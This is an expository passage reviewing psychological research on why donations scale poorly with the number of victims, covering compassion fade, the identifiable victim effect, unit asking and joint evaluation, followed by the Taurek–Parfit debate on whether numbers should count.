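A power curve with a β of 0.19 fits the flood payments well but doesn't explain why people would pay so little for each extra life. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, which don't all account for the same pattern. Overlooking numbers could produce scope insensitivity, but compassion fade requires a process that makes an extra victim reduce the total given, and the identifiable victim effect requires one that works even when the number of victims stays the same.

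### Feeling for a typical victim

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, propose that people often value a group by thinking of a typical member, or prototype, and reacting to that. In the bird survey, for example, a shopper might picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil and name a sum that matches how bad the picture makes her feel. She pictures one bird whether the nets would save 2,000 or 200,000, so the sum hardly changes.

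If this is right, a stated payment is mainly an expression of feeling, and answers to questions that don't mention money should rank causes in nearly the same order. Kahneman and Ritov tested this in 1994 by asking 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum about 37 public problems, such as pollution that threatened the peregrine falcon. Some visitors said what they would pay towards a solution. Others rated their political support for it, the importance of the problem, or the satisfaction they would expect from contributing. Ranking the problems by average stated payment gave an order similar to those from the other answers, with rank correlations of .84 for support, .84 for satisfaction and .76 for importance (1 would be a perfect match).

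Each visitor answered only one kind of question, so the match can't come from visitors trying to be consistent. But an economist would expect the match too, since people with ordinary preferences should pay more for what they find important. The test also didn't vary how many falcons were at stake, so it is better evidence that payments reflect feelings than that feelings are insensitive to numbers.

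Payments can also depend on things that don't affect feelings. In mock court cases about companies that had injured customers, people awarded larger punitive damages against larger companies but were no more outraged by what those companies had done. Kahneman and colleagues therefore treat a dollar answer as the sum of a shared feeling, something specific to the dollar scale, and noise. The number of victims could affect the second part, which would explain why payments often rise a little with that number, but this flexibility makes the theory harder to refute.

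In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), Paul Slovic asks why people who would exert themselves to rescue one person become indifferent to someone who is "one of many". He argues that a mental image of the victim, and attention to that image, produce the feeling that motivates people to help. Identifying a victim by name and photograph gives donors a clearer image than a statistic, which gives them nothing to picture. If he is right, donors who picture a victim more clearly should feel more sympathy and therefore give more.

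*Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* tested this chain with 168 people in Bonn. They said how much they would give to help one or five starving African children from a group of 100, then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages below count any offer above €250 as €250.

| | One identified child | Five identified children | One unidentified child | Five unidentified children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
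| Offer | €64.05 | €35.18 | €33.16 | €51.14 |
| Coherence of mental image | 3.81 | 3.60 | 3.02 | 2.95 |
| Sympathy | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.28 | 5.24 |
| Perceived impact of a gift | 4.10 | 3.83 | 4.02 | 4.14 |

Identification made the mental image more coherent. People with a more coherent image reported more sympathy, and people with more sympathy offered more money. The researchers conclude that this sequence explains the effect of identification, but it accounts for only about a fifteenth of the effect. Multiplying the three standardized coefficients (.20, .17 and .29) gives about .01, while the overall association between identification and offers was about .15.

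In the second study, another 168 people, in Oregon, could give real money from their $14 fee to Rokia or to an unnamed child in Africa. Rokia's name and picture again produced a more coherent image, and a more coherent image again went with more sympathy. But donations were no higher for Rokia, averaging about $2.74 compared with $2.94 for the unnamed child.

Emotion can also make people less willing to help an identified person. In *The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making*, Wiss, Andersson and colleagues (2015) asked people to allocate vaccines. In two of their three experiments, identifying a single recipient had either no effect or a negative one. They traced the negative effect to participants' emotional reactance.

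### Divided attention

Victims may also compete for attention. A donor looking at eight children would spend less time on each and so feel less for each. If so, a child should evoke less sympathy when other children are in view, even if the viewer has to judge only that child.

In *Attentional mechanisms in the generation of sympathy*, Dickert and Slovic (2009) tested this using Kogut and Ritov's photographs of sick children. In the first experiment, 58 people in Oregon each made 64 ratings. Each time, they rated their sympathy for one child from 0 to 300. The child appeared either alone or with seven others. A red dot marked the child to rate, either before the pictures appeared, so participants knew where to look, or after the pictures had gone, so they had to rely on memory.

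| When the dot appeared | Child alone | Child among seven others | Difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pictures | 183.3 | 175.8 | 0.24 |
| After the pictures | 184.4 | 163.1 | 0.51 |

The other children lowered sympathy less when participants could focus on the right child from the start, as the attention account predicts. In a second experiment, 48 people in Germany saw the child alone or with three others. Sympathy was again lower when other children were present, but this time the timing of the dot marking the child to rate made no significant difference. Participants could nearly always recognize the marked child afterwards, so confusion about whom to rate doesn't explain the result.

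These effects on sympathy for one child are small. In the first experiment, the presence of seven others reduced sympathy by about 8%. If viewers felt 92% as much for each of eight children, their total sympathy would still be more than seven times what they felt for one. Even if they split a fixed amount of attention equally among the children, the total would stay the same, which would produce scope insensitivity but not compassion fade. Giving would fall only if donors responded to how they feel about the average victim, which neither experiment tested.

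In an online experiment, 452 people read about an earthquake in Indonesia alongside a photograph of one, two or three displaced children. The screen was blurred except for a small circle around the cursor, which showed the researchers where participants were looking. When there were two children instead of one, each child got 26% less viewing time, and imagined donations were 12% lower. But together the two children got almost one and a half times as much viewing time as the single child. Divided attention can't explain the lower donations unless donors average across the children.

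### One person as a coherent unit

Cameron and Payne, in *Escaping Affect* (2011), describe an explanation based on work by the psychologists David Hamilton and Steven Sherman. People expect an individual to have a consistent character and goals, so they try to form a single impression of that person. They see a group as a looser collection, think about it less deeply and feel less for it. Feeling would therefore drop between one victim and two, with little further decline, and the drop should disappear if the group seems like a unit.

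The study in which students offered more to eight siblings than to eight unrelated children fits this prediction, although students also rated the siblings as needier. The ratings from Bonn fit it less well. Participants' mental image of five identified children was almost as coherent as their image of one (3.60 against 3.81, a difference that chance could easily explain), yet they offered the five children little more than half as much. The researchers measured coherence with a single question, which may have missed what matters, but it was still a fairly direct measure of the proposed cause.

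In their vaccine experiments, Wiss and colleagues found that identification had a more consistent positive effect for groups than for individuals. This also fits poorly with the idea that identification helps by letting people form an impression of one coherent person, because the effect should then be more consistent for individuals.

### Holding feelings back

Cameron and Payne favor the idea that people who are about to see many victims hold back their compassion because they expect it to be painful or expensive. If so, only people who have a reason to avoid compassion and are good at controlling their emotions should feel less of it as the number of victims grows. The other explanations give no reason to expect either condition to matter.

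In their first experiment, 120 students saw the pictures, names and ages of either one child or eight from Darfur, in Sudan. Half the students expected only to rate their feelings. The other half also expected to say how much they would donate. Students who weren't expecting a donation request felt more compassion for eight children than for one (p = .05). Among those who were expecting a request, compassion was slightly lower for eight, but not significantly so (p = .28). The two patterns differed significantly (p = .03). The result is therefore better evidence that expecting a request removes the usual rise in compassion than that it causes a fall.

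The second experiment tested the role of skill at controlling emotions. For one minute, 60 students moved a slider to show how upset they felt about one, four or eight children, knowing that a request for money would follow. Students who reported little trouble controlling their emotions were less upset about larger groups (p = .001), while those who reported a lot of trouble showed no significant difference by group size. The gap between the two kinds of student became significant only after 30 seconds. Feelings about the larger groups didn't rise and then drop, which suggested to Cameron and Payne that skilled students were preventing the emotion rather than suppressing it once it had begun.

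In the third experiment, Cameron and Payne randomly assigned 112 students either to stay detached or to let themselves feel. During the second half of the minute, students trying to stay detached were more upset about one child than about eight (p = .03), while the others showed no significant difference (p = .31). Random assignment makes this the strongest of the three designs. But the instruction to stay detached did not significantly reduce feelings about eight children (p = .32) or about one (p = .89), so it is unclear how much emotion it held back. The main outcome in all three experiments was students' feelings rather than how much they gave.

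*Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues, 2022) repeated the first experiment online with 1,177 Americans. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one (*d* of about 0.29), and leading them to expect a request for money made no difference (p = .91). Their mood also worsened more after seeing eight children, which we wouldn't expect if they were shielding themselves from distress.

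However, warning participants about a request had little effect on whether they expected one. Afterwards, 67% of those who were warned said they had expected a request, compared with 59% of those who weren't warned. Pictures of children in a war zone probably look like a charity appeal with or without a warning. Hagman and colleagues therefore regrouped participants by whether they said they had expected a request. Those who had expected one still felt more compassion for eight children than for one child.

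They also measured difficulty in controlling emotions, and among about 440 participants it did not change the effect of the number of children (p = .49). This is evidence against the second experiment's result as well, though they used a shorter questionnaire and a single compassion rating instead of a slider. In another experiment, with 237 people, those skilled at regulating their emotions felt less concern for several children than for one, so the role of skill remains unclear. The larger study does not test the third experiment's result, because no one in it was told to stay detached.

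Slovic and Västfjäll, who favor the rival idea that feeling is simply insensitive to large numbers, co-wrote the replication, but its results don't support their theory either. If people feel more for eight children than for one, there is no collapse of compassion for either theory to explain.

### A drop in the bucket

A donor who reads that millions of people are hungry may decide that $5 would make no difference. She then expects little satisfaction from giving and little regret if she refuses. On this explanation, the number of people her gift won't reach discourages her, even if her sympathy for the victims stays the same.

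*Different Mechanisms Underlie the Identified Victim Effect* (Erlandsson, 2013) compared perceived impact with sympathy, distress and a sense of responsibility. In one experiment, 40 people considered a vaccine that would cure 275 children with meningitis. The total number of sick children fell over four versions, so the vaccine cured a growing share of them. People became more willing to help, and their belief that helping would be useful rose faster than any other reaction. In another experiment, 58 people read about a children's village in Africa in which one child gradually became more identifiable. Sympathy best accounted for the increase in their willingness to help.

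*Emotional reactions, perceived impact and perceived responsibility mediate the identifiable victim effect* (Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström, 2015) reports the same division, which suggests that proportion dominance and the identifiable victim effect have different causes. One weakness of the 2013 experiments is that each participant read all four versions and rated their reactions to each, so they could easily see what was changing and adjust their answers to make sense of it.

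Perceived impact doesn't explain the singularity effect well. In Kogut and Ritov's experiments, full funding would save every child in the appeal, and students thought the appeal for eight was about as likely to reach its target as the appeal for one. The students Cameron and Payne tested and the people in Bonn also thought their help would be about equally useful in both cases.

The explanation has more support when an appeal mentions victims whom the gift won't help. In the Oregon study, half the participants read that the child was one of 20,000 desperately poor children in the region. This half rated the impact of a gift at 2.59 out of 7, compared with 3.04 for the other half (p = .08). People who saw less impact expected less regret if they gave nothing, and people who expected less regret gave less. But mentioning the 20,000 children had no significant effect on gifts.

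*Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence. It linked lower helping for larger groups to people expecting to feel less good about helping and believing their help would have less impact. Empathic concern for the victims did not fall significantly as groups grew, and it accounted for less of the drop in helping than either of those expectations. The term "compassion fade" may therefore be misleading if larger groups reduce the appeal of giving rather than compassion for the people in need.

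This counts against the theory that feeling for victims weakens as their number grows, but less strongly against the version that Västfjäll and colleagues defend. They treat compassion as a mainly positive feeling that draws people towards helping, and they accept that distress may increase with the number of victims. Their "compassion" is close to what Butts and colleagues measured as expected good feeling, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

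Personal experience may affect how much people think they can help. In research described by Medical Xpress (2019), Daniel Lim and David DeSteno found that people who had faced adversity were more resistant to compassion fade because they believed they could help. DeSteno suggests that these people have received small acts of kindness and know how much such acts can matter. However, researchers can't assign adversity at random, and people who have been through a serious illness or violence may differ from others in many ways besides their confidence that they can help.

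### Avoiding guilt

The explanations so far mostly assume that people give because they want to help or expect to enjoy it. People may also give because refusing would make them feel guilty. Naming a child could make refusing feel more personal and so increase donations from people who would rather keep their money.

*Giving (in) to help an identified person* (Vu, Molho and colleagues, 2023) tested whether guilt drives the identifiable victim effect by letting people avoid finding out whether their choice would hurt a child. Participants chose between 60 pence for themselves with 10 pence for a child in poverty, and 50 pence for each. Some saw all the amounts. Others saw only their own, and knew there was a 50% chance that the option paying them 60 pence was also the better one for the child. They could click to see the child's amounts for free. Someone who gives out of concern should click,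 while someone who gives to avoid guilt may prefer not to know. If guilt drives the effect, the effect should shrink when people can stay ignorant, and more people should choose ignorance when the child is identified.

In the first experiment, the researchers paired 1,765 participants with an anonymous child either before or after the decision. In the second, some of the 1,737 participants saw the child's photograph, name, age, gender and nationality. The researchers measured the share of people who chose the generous option among those who saw all the amounts.

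| Experiment | Child already chosen or identified | Child not yet chosen or unidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen in advance | 93% | 92% |
| Identified by name and photograph | 91% | 93% |

More than half of the participants who could avoid the information did so, and this had a large effect on giving. When the generous option cost them money, only about 60% of those who could avoid the information chose it. Some giving therefore depends on having to face the consequences of a refusal. But participants were no more likely to avoid the information when the child was identified (52%) than when the child was unidentified (57%).

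These results don't rule out a role for guilt in the identifiable victim effect, because the effect itself didn't appear. Over 90% of people were already choosing the generous option, so identification could raise that share only slightly. The researchers had expected about 53% when they planned their sample. Being generous cost participants only 10 pence and gained the child 40, so a higher cost might have left more room for an increase.

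That excuse doesn't apply to people who could stay ignorant, because far fewer of them were generous. In the second experiment, 64% of them chose the generous option for the identified child and 66% for the unidentified one. In the first, the share was somewhat higher for a child chosen in advance, the opposite of what the guilt explanation predicts, but Vu and colleagues found no significant interaction.

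### When there is no effect to explain

Several of these experiments, designed to explain a difference in giving or compassion, didn't find one. One possible reason is that opposing processes cancel out. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* points out that the explanations are compatible and that each probably plays some part. Eight children might arouse more compassion than one but make a gift seem less useful, leaving donations unchanged. To show this, researchers would have to remove one process and see giving change. Until they do, a simpler reading is that the difference is small or absent under the conditions tested.

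Scope insensitivity is better established and still needs an explanation. A good candidate is that people value a group by its typical member, which would produce a flat response without a collapse of compassion. The theories of coherent units and restrained emotion mainly explain a fall in feeling or giving, and it is much less certain that this fall occurs.

Even where an effect appears, most of the evidence about its cause comes from mediation analysis. Researchers randomly assign people to different appeals, measure something such as sympathy, and estimate how much of the effect on giving passes through it. But they don't randomly assign sympathy, so its correlation with giving may not be causal. Suppose warm-hearted people report more sympathy and also give more, and a photograph raises everyone's sympathy by one point without changing what they give. If each point of sympathy goes with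 an extra $2 among people who saw the same appeal, researchers will estimate that the photograph raises gifts by $2 through sympathy, offset by an unexplained direct effect of −$2.

The Oregon study has a similar pattern. Mentioning the 20,000 other children had a statistically significant negative effect on gifts through impact and regret, but no significant effect overall. A model in which regret came before impact fitted the data nearly as well. Participants decided what to give before they rated their feelings, so someone who had just given nothing may have reported less regret to justify it.

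A better test changes the proposed cause directly. When Moche and colleagues had people imagine a poor child in detail, sympathy and distress rose but offers did not rise significantly, which counts against the idea that stronger feeling is enough to increase giving. The arithmetic task that seemed to lower gifts to Rokia supports a role for feeling, though calculation could have changed more than feeling. Perceived impact would be easier to isolate. Researchers could tell some donors exactly what $5 would do for each child, vary the number of children separately, and see whether the information changes how gifts vary with the number.

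## Do the patterns survive when people compare options side by side?

In most experiments comparing appeals for one victim and for several, each participant saw only one appeal. Suppose an appeal says that a charity's program will save 4,500 lives. Few readers know whether that is a lot for an aid program, so the number may barely affect what they give. If they learn that another program would save 1,500 lives for the same money, they can see that the first would save three times as many.

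The psychologist Christopher Hsee's 1996 evaluability hypothesis holds that features that are hard to judge on their own have little influence when people see one option at a time (separate evaluation) and more when they can compare options (joint evaluation). Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation*, recounts Hsee's experiment with two dictionaries, one in mint condition and the other with more entries but a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, since anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad but few people know how many entries a good dictionary has. People who saw both offered more for the one with more entries.

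Most people agree that saving more lives is better, but the number is hard to judge alone. A photograph moves people immediately, but few think it makes a life worth more. We would therefore expect donors to respond more to faces when they see one option at a time (separate evaluation) and more to numbers when they compare options side by side (joint evaluation). In an experiment by Hsee and colleagues, people offered no more to save 200 polar bears than 100 when they saw only one of the numbers, but almost twice as much for 200 when they saw both.

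### One child or seven

Kogut and Ritov tested the singularity effect in this way with 185 students who had just earned 20 shekels. Some saw an appeal for one identified child with a life-threatening illness, some saw an appeal for seven, and the rest saw both appeals on the same page. The table gives average gifts in shekels.

| What students saw | Students | Gift to the child | Gift to the seven | Total gift |
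|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the child | 32 | 9.50 | – | 9.50 |
| Only the group | 30 | – | 5.60 | 5.60 |
| Both, and could give to both | 61 | 2.45 | 3.04 | 5.49 |
| Both, but could give to only one | 62 | 2.29 | 5.29 | 7.58 |

The preference for the single child disappeared when students could give to both. Of the 37 who gave anything, 20 gave the same amount to each appeal. When students could give to only one, the group received more than twice as much as the child, a statistically significant difference. Kogut and Ritov report that 43 of these 62 students chose the group, but about a third of the 62 gave nothing. The percentages of zero gifts imply that about 28 students gave to the group and 14 to the child.

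Seeing both appeals mainly reduced gifts to the child. It did not increase gifts to the group, which averaged 5.60 shekels when students saw only the group and 5.29 when they had to choose. Competition for the same money likely explains some of the drop in gifts to the child, but students who saw both appeals also gave significantly less in total than students who saw only the child.

Splitting the money equally is also far from valuing each child equally. The drug cost the same in both appeals, so a student who wanted to save as many children as possible would have given everything to the group. Kogut and Ritov made the choice slightly less stark by leaving the single child out of the group picture. If the child had been in the group, giving only to that child would have implied that the others' lives were worth nothing.

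Garinther, Arrow and Razavi (2021), in *Victim Number Effects in Charitable Giving*, found a clearer preference for larger groups. In three online experiments, 1,348 participants responded to several appeals for groups of different sizes, up to twelve people. They donated more to larger groups whether the appeals came in ascending or random order, and whether or not they saw an overview of all the appeals first. Garinther and colleagues describe these decisions as egalitarian, but simply giving more to larger groups is a weak form of equality. Valuing each person equally would mean giving six times as much to help twelve people as to help two, if each person received the same benefit.

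Garinther and colleagues' result conflicts with the Swedish experiment in which students with sensors on their faces gave slightly less to eight children than to one, even though each student saw both appeals. Those appeals came in separate blocks, which may have discouraged comparison. Garinther and colleagues also had a sample more than ten times larger, so their study is better evidence of how people respond to several appeals in a short time.

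### Faces, shares and nationality

Comparison affects some preferences more than others. In ten experiments, Erlandsson asked 9,187 people about imaginary medical projects. Participants rated one project, rated two side by side, or had to choose between two.

People somewhat favored identified patients under all three methods when both projects would treat three patients, but they did not favor the identified patient under any method when the choice was between one identified patient and three unidentified ones. This is hard to reconcile with the evaluability hypothesis, which predicts a preference for the identified patient in separate evaluation. The results suggest that identification can sway people when the numbers are equal but rarely outweighs two extra lives. Wiss and colleagues, who also used joint evaluation, found that identifying a single vaccine recipient often didn't help.

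Proportion dominance was stronger. When people rated the projects separately, they gave 73 out of 100 to one that would treat four out of four patients, and 44 to one that would treat six out of 100 patients. Side by side, the ratings were 80 and 63. When people had to choose, 46% still chose to treat the four. In a second experiment, 38% chose to treat four out of five patients instead of six out of 100. With only about 60 or 70 people choosing in each experiment, neither result differs clearly from an even split. Comparison made people pay more attention to the number treated, but many were still willing to treat two fewer patients to help a larger share.

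Comparing options side by side can also reveal a bias that doesn't appear when people judge each option separately, so it doesn't always make them impartial. People gave similar ratings to projects for fellow citizens and for foreigners when they saw only one of them, but 85% chose the project for fellow citizens when they compared two that would treat equal numbers of people.

### Asking about one person first

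Fundraisers can use unit asking to encourage comparison without a second appeal. Donors first say how much they would give to help one person, then decide how much to give to the whole group. Hsee and colleagues introduced the method in *Unit Asking* (2013) and found that it greatly increased donations in both real and imagined fundraising campaigns. They argue that donors name about as much for one person as they would otherwise have given to the group, then feel they should give more to the group to be consistent.

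Simmons (2013), in *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations*, repeated the imagined appeal for Christmas presents for 20 kindergarten children. The effect size in the original experiment was *d* = 0.88, with about 45 people per group. Simmons found 0.24 with similar materials and about 100 people per group, and 0.48 with the original materials and about 150. Only the larger replication was statistically significant. In both replications, people who were asked just about the 20 children offered more than people who were asked just about one child, so separate judgments were somewhat sensitive to scope.

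Later experiments found the same increase. Karlsson, Hellström and colleagues (2020) showed in *Unit Asking — a method for increasing donations* that the method raised donations for children, animals and the environment. Moche and colleagues tested it four times, in experiments about kindergarten children and hospital patients, and each time it roughly doubled the average stated gift. The increase did not detectably depend on whether the appeal identified a child.

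Unit asking seemed to change how people reacted to an identified child. In the cancer experiment, people who read the letter from a dead girl's parents reported more sympathy and concern than people who read about the hospital's work, but only if nobody had first asked them about helping one child. Moche and colleagues also found that having people rate their feelings before naming a sum raised the average offer from $34.77 to $49.33, but made no significant difference after unit asking.

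Doubling the average gift doesn't make people more sensitive to numbers, though. If unit asking doubles gifts for both 20 and 200 children, the scope exponent (β) stays the same. To find out whether unit asking raises β, researchers have to vary group size.

Moche and colleagues tested unit asking in their last experiment. Without it, β was 0.28. With it, people offered an average of $62.92 for 20 children and $203.67 for 200, so β rose to 0.51. The interaction was statistically significant (p = .015), but the $203.67 average is very imprecise because a few people named huge sums. The uncertainty in that average alone means β after unit asking could be anywhere from about 0.29 to 0.66.

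*Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023) reports less encouraging results. In four donation studies with 2,045 people in total, unit asking increased gifts, but the gifts did not rise with the size of the group. Asking about a series of progressively larger groups raised gifts further in three of the four studies, but again didn't make people more sensitive to the final number. A fifth study, with 537 people, used contingent valuation instead of donations and found sensitivity to scope with every way of asking.

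Unit asking is therefore a promising way to raise more money, but it is unclear whether it makes donors care more about the difference between 20 children and 200. Part of the increase may also come from a hint in the questions, since someone who has just offered $10 for one child may guess that the fundraiser expects more for twenty.

### Thinking harder

If people neglect numbers because they rely on feeling, asking them to think carefully might reduce this neglect. Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Thinking, good and bad?* with 245 students in Israel and 655 people in Sweden, most of them students. Participants read about one identified child with cancer or eight, and said how much of a raffle prize they would donate if they won.

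Some participants answered without being prompted to deliberate. Others first read an instruction to rely only on rational considerations, or rated how much four considerations, including empathy and the number of children, should matter. The two kinds of deliberation had broadly similar effects, so the table combines them.

| Average pledge | One child, no instruction | One child, after deliberation | Eight children, no instruction | Eight children, after deliberation |
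|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel (shekels) | 64.98 | 46.63 | 39.20 | 52.06 |
| Sweden (kronor) | 130.5 | 111.4 | 121.4 | 132.5 |

In Israel, deliberation significantly reduced pledges to the single child. In Sweden, the average pledge didn't drop significantly (p = .12), but the share of people willing to give the child anything fell from 78% to 68% (p = .049). Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues conclude that deliberation reduces help for one child without reliably raising help for eight, and so lowers giving overall. This resembles the earlier finding that teaching people about the identifiable victim effect lowered gifts to Rokia without raising gifts to famine victims.

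However, the evidence that deliberation leaves help for the group unchanged is weak. Pledges to eight children rose by a third in Israel (p = .08) and by 9% in Sweden (p = .39). Average pledges across the appeals for one child and for eight fell by only about 5% in Israel and 3% in Sweden, and neither change was significant. The results fit a shift in giving from one child to eight about as well as they fit a general loss of generosity.

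### Skill with numbers

People who understand numbers easily might be more sensitive to them. In *Numeracy as a precursor to pro-social behavior*, Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2011) measured this skill with 15 questions, such as how many of 1,000 people would win a prize if each had a 1% chance.

In the first experiment, 174 people considered helping a starving child described as either "one out of 100" or "one percent out of 100". Less numerate people typically offered about two and a half times as much with the first wording, while the wording made no significant difference to more numerate people. This pattern appeared only when the researchers split participants into high- and low-numeracy groups, not when they used the full range of numeracy scores, so it may not be robust.

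The second experiment appears to be the study of mental images in Bonn, since the sample size, design and average ratings match. Identification significantly favored one child over five among less numerate people but not among more numerate people, though a direct test found no evidence that the two groups differed (p = .67). Among more numerate people, offers were more closely related to the perceived impact of a gift (r = .59) than to the clarity of their mental image (r = .03). Better number skills may therefore change what donors pay attention to, but there is little sign that they remove the singularity effect.

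Donors can also neglect numbers unrelated to the number of victims. *Empathic and Numerate Giving* (Reinstein and Bergh, 2020) reports six experiments on how people respond to images of victims and information about how charities spend their money. Such experiments bear on whether donors use figures about a charity's performance. A donor could ignore those figures and still give more to larger groups of victims.

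### How much the question matters

Of the methods tested, unit asking has the best evidence for increasing help for many victims. Presenting victims as a single unit may also work. *More for the many* reports higher donations for children who form a family and for endangered animals shown moving in unison. Comparing options side by side can make people favor the larger group, but in Kogut and Ritov's experiment it did so by lowering gifts to one child. Deliberation also reduces help for a single victim, and its effect on help for many is uncertain.

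The next table shows how much β changed when people could compare.

| What varied | Number multiplied by | β without comparison | β with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsee and colleagues, polar bears | 2 | about 0 | nearly 1 |
| Kogut and Ritov, identified children | 7 | −0.27 | 0.11, when students could give to both |
| Moche and colleagues, kindergarten children | 10 | 0.28 | 0.51, after unit asking |

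Comparing options side by side raised β in all three cases, and for Kogut and Ritov's children it turned a fall in giving into a slight rise. The response came close to proportional only for polar bears, but the number of bears only doubled, so people could easily afford a proportional rise.

Comparing options also doesn't guarantee that people respond strongly to scale. Each participant in the flood task valued twelve projects, yet β was still only about 0.19. How a question is asked can determine whether people favor one child or several, but even when people see both numbers, their giving usually rises by a much smaller proportion than the size of the group.

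## Are these patterns mistakes?

The usual argument that these patterns are mistakes assumes that every life counts equally. If so, saving ten children is ten times as good as saving one, and someone who will pay only slightly more to save ten is undervaluing them. Another argument is that people's choices are inconsistent. If people give more to one child than to seven when they see only one of the appeals, but favor the seven when they see both, they can't be right both times.

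The argument from equality assumes that the value of equal lives can be summed, and that people should give in proportion to the good their gifts do. The philosopher John Taurek denied the first assumption. The second is weaker still, because donors often have sensible reasons to give the same amount to a small crisis and a large one.

### Does equality require proportion?

A child's importance doesn't seem to depend on how many other children are in danger. This counts against the view that saving more lives is better but each additional life adds less value. The children don't come in any order, so no particular child is the tenth, whose life would add less than the others. If ten children share the total value equally and the scope exponent (β) is 0.2, each counts for 16% of what she would count for alone.

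Valuing lives this way would also lead to worse decisions. Suppose a rescue team can either save one hiker for certain or take a 50% chance of saving a group of eight, which would save four people on average. A team leader who valued lives with the β of 0.19 from the flood payments would value saving eight people about 1.5 times as much as saving one. Half of 1.5 is less than one, so she would save the single hiker. Over 100 such rescues, her team would save 100 people instead of about 400.

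If the nine hikers didn't know who would end up alone, they would want the team to try to save the eight. That policy gives each of them a 44% chance of survival, compared with 11% if the team always saves the single hiker. Some caution about gambling with lives may be reasonable, but it doesn't imply that the eighth hiker matters less than the first.

### Can both choices be right?

In Kogut and Ritov's experiment, some students saw one appeal and others saw both, so nobody contradicted themselves. But because the students were randomly assigned, some would probably have switched if they had been in the other condition.

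Switching isn't always inconsistent either. A donor who sees only the appeal for one child may not know that the same money could go towards saving seven. If she gives less to the child after finding out, she is like a shopper who changes her mind after finding a better offer. But this doesn't explain why students who saw only the group gave less than students who saw only the single child, because neither set of students knew of another option.

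A true reversal shows that at least one of the two judgments is wrong, but not which one. To conclude that the preference for seven children is right, we need a separate reason to think that numbers matter. People tend to trust the side-by-side judgment because it uses more information, but comparing projects also made Erlandsson's participants favor fellow citizens over foreigners, and few people would say this corrected a bias against fellow citizens.

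### What a gift reveals

Suppose a donor gives the same amount for children's medicine whether 1,000 or 10,000 children need it. If she cares equally about every child, she should give until she would rather keep the next dollar than spend it on medicine. The number of children in need doesn't affect that decision unless it changes what a dollar achieves. Giving the same amount in both cases therefore doesn't mean she thinks 10,000 sick children are no worse than 1,000.

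However, her money does more good in the larger crisis if other donors would have paid for all 1,000 children anyway, and it may do less good there if the crisis has overwhelmed the clinics.

A limited budget doesn't justify saving one child when the same sum would save eight, or giving less when the appeal is for eight, because each dollar given to the eight does eight times as much good. If only one appeal arrives, a donor with a fixed charity budget could still reasonably send $50 to either one. She might give less to the eight if she only wanted to help a set number of children, but then she wouldn't be counting the others equally.

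The bird survey also varied how much good a program would do. Limited budgets explain why a hundredfold increase in the number of birds didn't raise payments a hundredfold, but they don't easily explain why payments didn't even double.

Warm glow, the satisfaction of giving, provides another defense. Someone who spends $20 on it is making no more of a mistake than someone who spends $20 on a concert ticket. If a photograph of one child gives her more satisfaction than a photograph of eight, she may get more for her money by helping the one. She is mistaken only if she thinks she is doing as much good as she can.

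This defense doesn't cover people who spend other people's money, like the imaginary ministers in the flood task. A minister's personal satisfaction is a poor reason for spending public funds. And even if a donor makes no reasoning error, we can still criticize them for caring more about how giving feels than about whom it helps.

### Taurek and Parfit on whether numbers count

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines that he owns a drug that six strangers need to survive. One needs all of it, while the other five need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would flip a coin to give each person an equal chance, even if the choice were between one person and fifty.

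Taurek asks us to suppose that David owns a drug that can save either him or five strangers. He thinks David may use it to save himself, and that the five would have no right to complain. If David may do this, Taurek argues, then a friend who owns the drug and cares more about David may save him too. But we don't normally think that liking someone cancels a serious duty to others, so Taurek concludes that there was no duty to save the five in the first place.

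Taurek also rejects the claim that five deaths are worse than one, asking for whom they would be worse. Each of the five would lose his life, but none would lose more than David, the one person who would die if the five were saved. Many people's minor headaches, Taurek says, don't add up to anyone having a migraine. He would save five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because their value to him adds up. But people matter to him because of what they themselves stand to lose, and no one suffers the combined loss.

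In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replies to Taurek that being allowed to favor yourself doesn't mean everyone else may favor you too. Perhaps a man may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life. It doesn't follow that a bystander who could save either one without losing anything himself may choose the arm. Taurek accepts that the bystander may, but Parfit thinks few people would agree.

Parfit also argues that suffering can add up even if nobody feels the total. One person who has fifty headaches suffers more than if she had one, although she never feels all fifty at once. In the same sense, there is more suffering if fifty people each have a headache than if only one does. On fairness, he argues that equal concern requires saving the larger group: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

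The reply works well against the claim that sums of suffering make no sense. It is less decisive if Taurek means that the sum exists but gives us no additional reason to act. Parfit says that, apart from the writer C. S. Lewis, he can think of no one else who accepts this version. The view is unpopular, but Taurek could accept its implications without contradicting himself.

Even if Taurek is right, his view gives little support to compassion fade. A coin toss doesn't favor a single stranger over a group. Taurek does let people favor someone they know and like, and a donor moved by a photograph of Rokia might say she now cares about the girl. But caring about Rokia is no reason to offer less when a second child also needs help, as Swedish students did when they saw Moussa beside her.

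Taurek also treats shared resources differently. He imagines a coast guard captain who can evacuate either a large group or a small one from an erupting volcanic island. If the islanders paid for the ship together without knowing where they would be during an eruption, they could all agree to a policy of saving the larger group, since it gives each of them the best chance of rescue, and the captain should then follow it. Taurek adds that people who knew they lived in the less populated south would have no such reason to agree. His argument therefore often supports helping the larger group when governments spend public money, but not when a policy would predictably neglect the same minority.

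Even if private donors don't have to give anything, others may still have grounds to object to how they choose. Parfit (1979), in *Correspondence*, considers someone who could save either one stranger or five, but only by making a heroic sacrifice. Parfit argues that choosing the much smaller good is open to criticism even if neither rescue is required. Someone who faces the same danger either way shouldn't save a trivial object instead of a person. Similarly, someone may be free to keep her $50, but she still needs a reason to spend it on saving one child when it could save eight.

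### Should identified people come first?

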